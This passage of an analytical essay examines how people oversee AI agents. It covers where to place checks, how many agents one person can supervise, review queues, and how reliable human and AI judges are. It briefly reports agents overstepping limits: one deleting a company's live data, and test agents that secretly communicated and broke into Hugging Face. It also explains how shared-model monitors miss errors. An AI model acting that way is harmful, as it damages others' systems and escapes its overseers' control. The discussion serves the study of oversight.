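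If all four steps tend to fail together on obscure suppliers, more than 66% of profiles will succeed at the first attempt and the chain will take less time than the formula predicts. But if failures persist across attempts, the chain will take longer, because the formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the worst case, the agent always succeeds for 66% of suppliers and never for the rest, so retrying is useless. If the analyst then checks once and writes the failed profiles by hand in 30 minutes each, the average time per profile rises from 7.6 minutes to 15.3, or about ten hours for all forty.

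Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a strong correlation between answers from the same model, which suggests that retries often repeat mistakes. If the analyst checked every step, only the failed steps would have to be redone, but the average would still be 23 minutes. It makes more sense to limit the number of retries or to give the second attempt to a different model.

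The assumption that checks catch everything matters more. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and is used. The table below shows what happens to the forty profiles when checks miss some failures but never reject good work. The detection rates are illustrative, since reviewers' real error rates vary with the work.

| Where the analyst checks | Failures each check catches | Minutes per profile | Wrong profiles accepted, out of 40 |
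|---|---|---|---|
| Finished profile only | 100% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Finished profile only | 80% | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Finished profile only | 50% | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| After every step | 80% | 21.7 | 3.4 |

The analyst spends less time as the checks get worse, because accepting a bad profile is quicker than sending it back. Choosing a plan only by how little human time it takes would therefore favour careless checking.

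More checks are not always better. If every check catches 80% of failures, checking after every step takes three times as long as one final check and prevents less than half an error across the whole report. Earlier checks can help, though, because some errors become harder to see later. If the agent has confused two companies with similar names, this may be obvious from the list of documents. It will be harder to spot in the finished profile, where every figure has a source and the figures agree with one another.

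If a final check catches half of failures and a check at each step catches 80%, the extra checks prevent about five wrong profiles. They would then be worth the time if a wrong profile causes more than about two hours of trouble on average. That seems likely when a large order depends on the report. The analyst could probably get much of this benefit from one extra check, just after the agent identifies the company.

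Checking a longer chain may also take longer. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that chaining still saves time if each added step lengthens the check by less than the step would take on its own. However, the person spends that extra time again at every retry. In the three-step example, one extra minute for each added step raises the time for the full chain from 15.6 minutes to 23.4. Checking after the second step and again after the third is then faster, at 20.2 minutes. If checking the analyst's whole chain takes as long as four separate checks, a profile takes 30 minutes, which is longer than it takes with a check after every step. Long chains therefore suit short, self-contained outputs, but not a profile that the analyst must trace back to its sources.

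The formula also assumes that the AI can discard a failed attempt and start again. If nobody can undo a step, such as the deletion at PocketOS, a person should check before the AI takes it, even if the formula puts the check later.

### A target for reliability instead of cost

Another approach is to decide how often each stretch of work should succeed and place the checks accordingly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) starts from how small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps in a row all succeed only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, all 100 succeed only 0.6% of the time.

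To keep every stretch above a target *R* when each step succeeds with probability *p*, a person has to check at least every

log *R* ÷ log *p*

steps, rounded down. For a target of 80%, that means every 22 steps at 99% reliability and every 4 steps at 95%. Liang writes that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve, but this seems too pessimistic, because at 99.9% the interval is already 223 steps. The 80% target is also a matter of choice, and a target of 90% would require a check every 10 steps at 99% reliability.

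About one stretch in five still fails at the 80% target, so meeting it doesn't make the whole job 80% reliable. The person has to notice each failure and have that stretch redone. The checks limit how much work an undetected error can spoil.

This rule gives quite different answers from the chaining model. If all steps are equally reliable and every check takes the same time, human time is lowest when each chain has only about a 37% chance of success. At 95% reliability per step, that means checking about every 20 steps, instead of every 4 under the 80% rule. Over 100 steps, the person then makes an average of about 14 checks, including retries, instead of 31. At 99%, human time is lowest when the person checks only at the end of the 100 steps, which averages about 2.7 checks with retries, instead of 6.

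The plan that takes less time is sensible when retries take almost no time or money and the final check is reliable, as when an agent writes code against a thorough set of tests. The person checking has to accept that most of the outputs they see will be wrong. For the supplier report, where errors become harder to see and a failed attempt may use up the afternoon, shorter stretches between checks are safer. At 90% per step, the analyst following the 80% rule would check each profile twice, which takes 12.3 minutes per supplier and just over eight hours in all. The analyst has only six hours, so would have to shorten the list, accept more risk on the less promising suppliers or find a more reliable agent.

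Both calculations treat a step as either right or wrong. Liang also considers small errors that add up, as when an agent estimates a supplier's total cost through a series of slightly inaccurate adjustments. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out. When each adjustment is typically off by 1% and the analyst can tolerate 5%, a check roughly every 25 steps is enough. Halving the typical error allows about four times as many steps between checks, whereas halving the failure rate in the right-or-wrong version only doubles the interval. If the errors all point the same way, for instance because every source is the supplier's own marketing, they reach 5% after five steps.

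### O-ring production

The multiplication in these formulas comes from the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the one faulty seal that caused the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas explains that Kremer considered products that need many steps, each of which must go well for the product to have value. The qualities of the steps therefore multiply, so one bad step lowers the value of all the others.

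An AI chain has the same structure, and so does Liang's run of 100 steps, but a chain can start again after a failure. As long as someone notices the failure, a weak step requires extra checks but does not ruin the product. If nobody notices, Kremer's model applies again, and a single wrong price can waste thirty-nine good profiles by sending the order to the wrong firm. A check is therefore worth more when the rest of the work is good, because an error would waste more good work.

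*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the rest, and a firm may do best to automate several at once. As in the chaining model, gains arrive in jumps, but here they come from the worker's freed time rather than from adjacent steps.

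Suppose the analyst splits six hours equally between defining terms, watching the agents, checking prices and rereading the draft, and that the quality of each job is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over the price checks, the other three jobs get two hours each instead of an hour and a half. If the report's quality is the product of the four jobs' qualities, the report improves as long as the machine checks prices at least 42% as well as the analyst did. That threshold is probably too low, because a second hour of rereading rarely finds as much as the first. The gain also depends on the analyst spending the freed time on the other three jobs.

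## How many agents can one person supervise?

The analyst can start forty agents at once but can attend to only one at a time. Robotics researchers met the same problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy, and the idea also applies to AI agents.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user then needs to understand the situation, decide what to do and give a new instruction.

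If we write *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time, a full cycle lasts *NT* + *IT*, and the person is busy for *IT* of it. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction *IT* ÷ (*NT* + *IT*) of the person's attention. The fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into one person:

(*NT* + *IT*) ÷ *IT* = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1.

An agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of the analyst's time, so the analyst can supervise five. That is 20 divided by 5, plus one for the agent that has the analyst's attention while the other four work.

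A higher fan-out does not always mean more gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If each agent took 40 minutes over the same work, the fan-out would rise from five to nine, but the analyst could still deal with only one agent every five minutes. A longer neglect time helps only if the agent gets more done in it. Time spent writing instructions also counts as interaction, so an agent that needs a very elaborate specification may have a low fan-out even if it then works alone for hours.

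### Waiting and switching

The formula assumes that the agents take turns neatly and that the person can move between them instantly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators of several drones and added waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If *W* is the total of these waits, the fan-out becomes

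*NT* ÷ (*IT* + *W*) + 1.

Suppose the analyst needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing. Each interaction then takes seven minutes instead of five, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.9. If each agent also waits five minutes for the analyst, the fan-out falls to 20 ÷ (7 + 5) + 1, or 2.7.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. The number still fell by 36% when the system was highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions.

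Their formula counts a minute that an agent spends waiting for its supervisor the same as a minute of the supervisor's attention. This makes sense for a drone with a failed sensor, but it is probably too pessimistic for an AI agent that has paused to ask a question, which usually does no harm while it waits. The formula fits better when an agent doesn't detect its own mistake. For example, an agent that is researching the wrong company will continue until somebody checks.

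Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas on twelve people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots in a maze. In each eight-minute session, participants tried to collect as many objects as possible and get every robot out before time ran out. The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six and then levelled off, while teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams. People did best overall with four to six robots. As the teams grew, people also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

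None of the formulas consistently predicted this result, partly because neglect time depended on the size of the team. People with two robots tended to micromanage them, whereas people with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Measuring how much attention a person gives two agents may therefore lead to an underestimate of how many that person could supervise. Including waiting time made the predictions more consistent but too low. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model, though the simple formula still helps show which delays matter.

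### The review queue

Many agents need most of their attention at the end, when someone has to review the output. Suppose a reviewer can clear six outputs an hour and five arrive. The reviewer has time to spare, yet the average output takes an hour to get through. If 5.7 arrive each hour, the average delay is 3.3 hours. In the standard model of a queue, the mean delay, including the review itself, is

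1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − arrivals per hour).

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean delay | Outputs waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 4.2 | 70% | 33 minutes | 2.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours | 19 |
| 6 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Delays build up despite the spare time because outputs arrive irregularly and some reviews take much longer than others. The reviewer cannot use idle time from a quiet period to clear a later rush. Near full capacity, a small increase in arrivals greatly lengthens the delay, and here 14% more work more than triples it.

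The model assumes one reviewer who takes outputs in order of arrival. It also assumes that outputs arrive at random, independently of one another and of the length of the queue, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean delays at 5 and 5.7 arrivals an hour would fall to 35 minutes and 1.75 hours. If outputs arrived in batches, the delays would be longer. The figures are long-run averages, and a queue close to capacity can take weeks of working time to reach them.

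Rejected work lengthens the queue because it has to be reviewed again after it is redone. If one output in ten needs to be redone, five new outputs an hour become about 5.6 reviews an hour, and the mean delay per review rises from 1 hour to 2.25 hours. If one in six needs to be redone, the reviewer has to do six reviews an hour and the queue never reaches a stable length. An agent whose work is rejected less often can therefore shorten the queue considerably, even if each review takes just as long.

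If agents stop until somebody answers them, the queue cannot grow endlessly, because a waiting agent adds nothing new to it. The next table shows results from this version of the model for agents that work alone for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 5 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random.

| Agents | Share of time the analyst is busy | Interactions per hour | Mean wait for attention |
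|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4 | none |
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 8.3 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 11.6 | 16 minutes |

With five agents, the number the simple formula gives, the analyst is idle a fifth of the time and the agents still have to wait. Adding three more agents raises output by about a fifth but leaves the analyst almost no time to think. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the analyst should supervise at most four agents.

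### Developers with several agents

Some software developers already supervise several agents at once, in numbers close to those from the robot studies. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at a time, and three was the most common number. One person sent small, separate problems to as many as 20 agents in the cloud.

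They usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. All 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or discovered that one had been waiting for an answer. One person found that reconciling agents' overlapping work in the same code took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to reduce these problems. Before the work starts, it identifies tasks that would change the same file or depend on one another, and proposes which tasks to run in parallel. While the agents run, it keeps a summary of each one's work and highlights on a dashboard any agent that has finished, stalled or asked a question.

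Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on a small software project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on a similar project without it. Each project had six tasks, and the researchers varied the order of the two conditions. With the tool, participants finished an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. The peak number of agents they ran at once averaged 3.25 with the tool and 2.31 without it.

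The tool did not clearly improve participants' sense of control, which rose from 3.94 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. They were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but reported almost no improvement in redirecting it. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the interviews suggest that the results differed because a developer can know that an agent has stalled without knowing what is wrong with its code. Some participants also felt they understood the work less well because they no longer had to piece together what each agent had done.

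The 63% probably overstates the gain in ordinary work. Participants did not have to review the code or merge it into a larger program, and in 20 minutes they had little time to forget anything. On the other hand, 14 of the 16 finished all six tasks with the tool, so the experiment could not measure how much more the fastest could have done. The experiment is good evidence that better displays reduce the effort of keeping track of agents, but judging the agents' work may take as much effort as before.

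Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Someone who tried to read everything would fall behind a single agent that wrote continuously, so a person supervising even two agents has to choose what to leave unread.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to make this choice by giving up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could switch this off. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

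Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a change in the method of oversight, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a user who sees every action in advance can refuse it and seldom needs to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they did let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The comparison also has a weakness, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it and may have behaved differently from the start.

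The agent often stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops in Anthropic's sample, was to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

These pauses let one person supervise more agents, because a person who can rely on an agent to ask for help doesn't have to watch it. But agents ask only about problems they recognise, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

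The median turn was also short, at about 45 seconds, so a user who needed another 45 seconds to read the result and reply would have had a fan-out of only two. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

Anthropic has since moved further away from manual approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that business customers who adopted the automatic mode shipped about 25% more code changes. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the customers who adopted the mode early may have been more productive anyway. Most requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But about 97 of every 100 decisions changed nothing, so asking users to make them is a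 poor use of attention if the few dangerous actions can be blocked in some other way.

### Where the work piles up

Lee (2026) reports in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. These figures count only changes that were finished and accepted. The system that stores the code became a bottleneck, and Rojas (2026) writes in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* that engineers built a replacement in five months.

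If people reviewed 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or the full working day of 625 people. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how one Anthropic team avoids this by looking for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or the number of changes engineers later have to undo. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) lists several layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval depending on the risk.

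The team's aim is sensible, but incidents and reversals reveal only mistakes that somebody notices. The team may also be relying on a dwindling understanding of the code, gained when people read more of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of the team's code and that nobody fully understands how it fits together. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which would have taken people far longer.

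Backlogs appear where people still have to handle each item, as with the possible software flaws that Anthropic's security project flagged. More agents searching for flaws would only add to the backlog.

Agents that help with checking may shorten it, but they also create work for people. Lee gives the example of an automated reviewer that raises ten objections, three of which lead to useful corrections. Someone still has to read the other seven, and if a second automated reviewer raises the same ten, a person may have to assess them twice. Lee sells software for managing this process, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

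### Ten agents or ten thousand

The management writer Tom Davenport argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need a person watching over them, and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport wants governments to outlaw large swarms.

The article gives no calculation for the figure of ten, but it is close to what researchers have found for direct supervision. Cummings and Mitchell reviewed simulations in which one operator could control between one and twelve aircraft. Davenport's main evidence is a series of incidents. In one, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

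In another case, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. People can check a proof without following the work of the agents that found it, so they may still be able to trust a result from a swarm this large. But OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had used the private data of a researcher who was close to a solution, and checking the proof could not settle this because it would not show what the agents had done to find it.

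People who run many agents usually supervise them through an orchestrator and look only at exceptions. Groth has put another orchestrator above the existing ones to chase stalled work and send a morning summary of the decisions that need a person. Separate agents review the code. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the software company Sentry, where an agent puts its questions and finished work into an inbox for people to respond to.

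Having an orchestrator review the agents' outputs is attractive because it can raise the fan-out. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes per output, the orchestrator reviews each output as soon as it is finished, and only one in ten needs the analyst's attention, for five minutes. The analyst can then leave each agent alone for an average of 200 minutes, and the fan-out rises from 5 to 200 ÷ 5 + 1, or 41, which would be enough to cover all forty suppliers.

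The drawback is that the analyst no longer sees most of the work. Forty-one agents produce about 120 outputs an hour. If 5% of them contain a serious error and the orchestrator catches 80% of those, about one bad output an hour gets through without anyone looking at it. The orchestrator may catch fewer if it runs on the same model as the other agents, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The drone experiments also suggest that 41 agents are too many even for someone who handles only exceptions, because people lose track of a system they rarely have to deal with.

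Groth's case shows how thin human review can become. One of the company's products merged 662 sets of changes in five days. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken Groth, who works alone, about 22 hours a day. The business may be doing well, but we can't tell from the number of accepted changes how many were mistakes. The arrangement also didn't work properly until Groth had a better model, because with an earlier one the orchestrator missed enough that Groth kept going back to the individual agents.

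Davenport is right that one person cannot follow what hundreds of agents are doing, but that doesn't show ten is the right legal limit, because the number of agents is a poor measure of the danger. One agent deleted PocketOS's live data in nine seconds, while forty agents that can only read public web pages and write to one folder could do much less damage. The best argument for a limit is that agents may coordinate in ways nobody planned, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, and an orchestrator that reports only exceptions might not report it.

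The analyst can reasonably use forty agents for the supplier report if their permissions are narrow and the orchestrator's filter is good. To test the filter, the analyst has to open some of the profiles that the orchestrator did not flag. Checking five would take about 25 minutes, and no other part of the arrangement could reveal a mistake that the orchestrator shares with the agents it supervises.

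## How reliably can people and machines judge what agents produce?

Opening five profiles helps only if the analyst can recognise a bad one. Reviewers sometimes reject good work and sometimes accept bad work. How far anyone can trust the accepted work depends on the rates of both errors and on how much of the work was good to begin with.

Suppose agents produce 100 outputs, of which 80 are good. A reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. The reviewer then accepts 72 good outputs and 6 bad ones, so 92% of accepted outputs are good. The reviewer also rejects 22 outputs, 8 of which were good.

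The next table varies the catch rate and the quality of the work. The reviewer still rejects 10% of good outputs.

| Good outputs before review | Good share of accepted outputs if the reviewer catches 50% of bad ones | If 70% | If 90% | Rejections that are mistaken, at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 75% | 90% | 13% |
| 80% | 88% | 92% | 97% | 36% |
| 95% | 97% | 98% | 99.4% | 73% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93% |

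A reviewer's catch rate greatly affects the percentage of correct judgments when half the work is bad, but hardly changes it when 99% is good, because someone who approved everything unread would already be right 99 times out of 100. The few errors may still be serious. Among 10,000 such outputs, 100 would be bad, and a reviewer who catches 70% of them would let 30 through.

Rare errors are also hard to find. When a fifth of outputs are bad, this reviewer finds about one for every 7 outputs read. When 1% are bad, the reviewer has to read about 143 to find one. The reviewer then raises 14 false alarms for every error found, and whoever has to act on the objections will probably start ignoring them. A small sample will often miss rare errors too. If 2 of the forty supplier profiles are wrong and the analyst checks 5 at random, there is a 24% chance of picking a wrong one. If the analyst catches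 70% of errors, the chance of noticing one falls to 17%.

Below a certain error rate, thorough checking takes more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which an AI reviewer checks drafts against company accounts. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. A full check takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer caught all of the planted errors with nine lookups, but only 48% with three and 32% with one. If agents improve until only 2% of drafts are wrong, it no longer makes sense to check every draft in full, and some errors will then get through.

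### How well people judge

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, although each comparison took more than an hour on average. If every comparison had a right answer and the experts erred independently, each expert would have been right about 82% of the time. Some pairs probably had no right answer, because competent people can want different things from the same report.

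Software provides a more practical test because maintainers of open-source projects have to decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Most of these had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have accepted only about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes were untidy or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

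To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. The 32% they rejected isn't quite an error rate, because standards change and the maintainers could not run their usual automated checks. On average, they rated the 47 changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches.

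If the reviewer in the first example rejected 32% of good outputs instead of 10%, the share of accepted work that is good would fall only from 92% to 90%. But nearly two thirds of the rejected outputs would be good, and agents would spend much of their time redoing them.

The study gave models from 2024 and 2025 one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and newer agents may well do better. The finding that a program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers should last longer.

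Fluent writing makes evaluation harder because readers notice polish but may miss that a source is absent. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous literature reviews in their own fields. They were told not to give too much weight to fluency or treat a long reference list as good coverage. AI drafts won only 23% of the decided matches against human drafts, and were especially weak at organising the field and suggesting further research.

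People without training may notice less. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked experts and lay people to rate emotional support written by AI. Agreement between two experts, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.80 on how soothing a reply was and 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem. Agreement between the lay ratings and the experts' average was only 0.53 and 0.51. Neither study varied fluency while keeping the content the same, so neither measures over-reliance directly. Still, the head of purchasing may find the supplier report clear and convincing without recognizing that its risk ratings are poor.

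### Proofs and tests

Machines can do some checks far more reliably than people. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are the most reliable, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Since they almost never accept a false proof, people can use them with very unreliable agents. Even if only 1% of attempts are correct, practically everything the checker accepts is correct, whereas only 3% of what the reviewer from the first example accepts would be.

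Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this "easy verification", because people can check the result with much less effort than it would take to understand how the machine found it. But a proof checker cannot check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts a list and prove that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A person therefore has to read the theorem, but not the proof.

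Tests are weaker because they try only some of the possible cases, and they can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests in coding benchmarks sometimes reject good solutions because they were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 problems had a change that failed the tests but was approved by maintainers. For these projects, failing the tests was good evidence that a change had a fault, but passing them was weak evidence that it was ready to use.

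### Rubrics and AI judges

Much of the supplier report, such as whether a profile is balanced, cannot be checked by a test or a formal proof. A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrower criteria that a person or a language model can apply.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks for agents, uses a language model to grade 90 of them against short statements that are each either true or false. When human annotators graded a sample of the same decisions, the model agreed with their consensus 89.9% of the time. It failed 16 of the 202 items that people passed (8%) and 64 of the 76 that people failed (84%), which is somewhat better than the reviewer in the first example.

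False alarms were more common on safety criteria, where failures were rarer. People overruled 7 of the model's 17 objections on those criteria, compared with 16 of its 80 objections overall. The researchers chose the sample partly by the model's verdicts, so these rates could differ in ordinary use.

Language models can score work much as an expert would when a detailed rubric describes what a good response contains. *SecRespond* (2026) tested how well agents respond to cyberattacks, and had three language models from different companies grade the work. A security expert then applied the same rubric at 60 points in the exercises. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's, and 98% were within one point of them. No judge noticeably favoured models from its own company. The comparison used only one expert.

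AI judges' agreement with experts varies more when the judges have less guidance. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. The AI judges in *What Users Cannot See* scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the experts' average, higher than the lay raters did. But when Zhao and colleagues used standard AI judges to rank literature reviews, the correlation with the experts' ranking was only about 0.47. The judges did worst on structure and research suggestions, where a good answer depends on knowing the field.

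### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

A language model judging without a rubric or a reference answer has to rely on what it already knows, so it may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having nine models judge other models' written answers. The models also answered a multiple-choice version of the questions, which showed how accurate each model was and which mistakes it shared with the judge.

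To measure similarity, they had to allow for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. What matters is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be. If the models matched on 91% of questions, the score would be

(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used a refinement of this measure that also accounts for whether two models give the same wrong answer and for the probability each model assigns to its answers.

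All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family approved 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Preventing models from judging their own work is therefore not enough to remove the bias. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

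A panel of judges may also contain less independent opinion than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

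9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about one time in eleven. People disagreed on many of the items, so the judges would probably do better on clearer questions.

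Using a reviewer from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.528 between models of the same family and 0.459 between models of different families. Suppose a second reviewer, as good as the first, checks the 78 outputs accepted in the first example, 6 of which are bad. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, about 1.8 bad outputs remain. If their misses are as correlated as the errors in Chen's study, about 4.0 remain with a reviewer from the same family and 3.7 with one from a different family. Chen measured mistakes in answering questions, so the correlation between reviewers could be higher or lower.

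When several reviewers check the same work, combining their lists of errors is more useful than having them vote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. A combined list keeps errors that only one reviewer noticed, which a majority vote would discard. But it also keeps every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak did not count. Three reviewers who each independently object to 10% of good outputs would together object to 27%.

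In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The supplier report can contain the same kind of error, because a profile can leave out a lawsuit without stating anything false. The analyst could require every profile to state the result of a lawsuit search, as with insolvency filings, so that a skipped search leaves a visible gap.

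### Correcting a judge's score

If people grade a small sample, they can use it to correct an AI judge's score for a much larger batch. Suppose the purchasing department has an AI judge grade 1,000 profiles, and it accepts 78% of them. Let *p* be that share, *s* the share of good profiles it accepts, and *f* the share of bad ones it accepts. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the estimate of the true share of good profiles is equivalent to

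(*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

To find *s* and *f*, people grade some profiles and compare their verdicts with the judge's. If the judge accepted 90 of 100 good profiles and 30 of 100 bad ones, the corrected estimate is (0.78 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), or 80%. With this judge, the raw score is too low when more than 75% of the work is good and too high when less is. If the share of good work rose from 50% to 80%, the raw score would rise only from 60% to 78%.

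With samples of this size, the corrected figure still has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 90%. If people had graded 200 random profiles without using the judge, the interval would have been narrower, about 74% to 86%. Collecting 100 bad profiles is also slow, since people would have to grade about 500 to find them.

A judge therefore has to be very accurate before it saves any human grading. By Lee and colleagues' formula, it must be right about 89% of the time on both good and bad outputs when 80% of the work is good, and about 96% of the time when 95% is good. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

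*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 56 pairings of a judge and a model. On text questions, calibrating the judge needed fewer human grades than grading directly in only 6 of the pairings, and on questions with images it did so in none.

A judge can have high accuracy and still be poor at judging. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 got roughly 81% of the questions right, so a judge that approved every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Calibrating Claude would have taken four times as many human grades as checking the answers directly.

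People can also use the agents' stated confidence to decide what to grade, even though models are often overconfident. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, graded a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. With 200 human grades, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got proportionally more grades, and 4.6 when every group got the same number. The analyst should therefore check some confident profiles as well as doubtful ones, or confident mistakes will go unnoticed.

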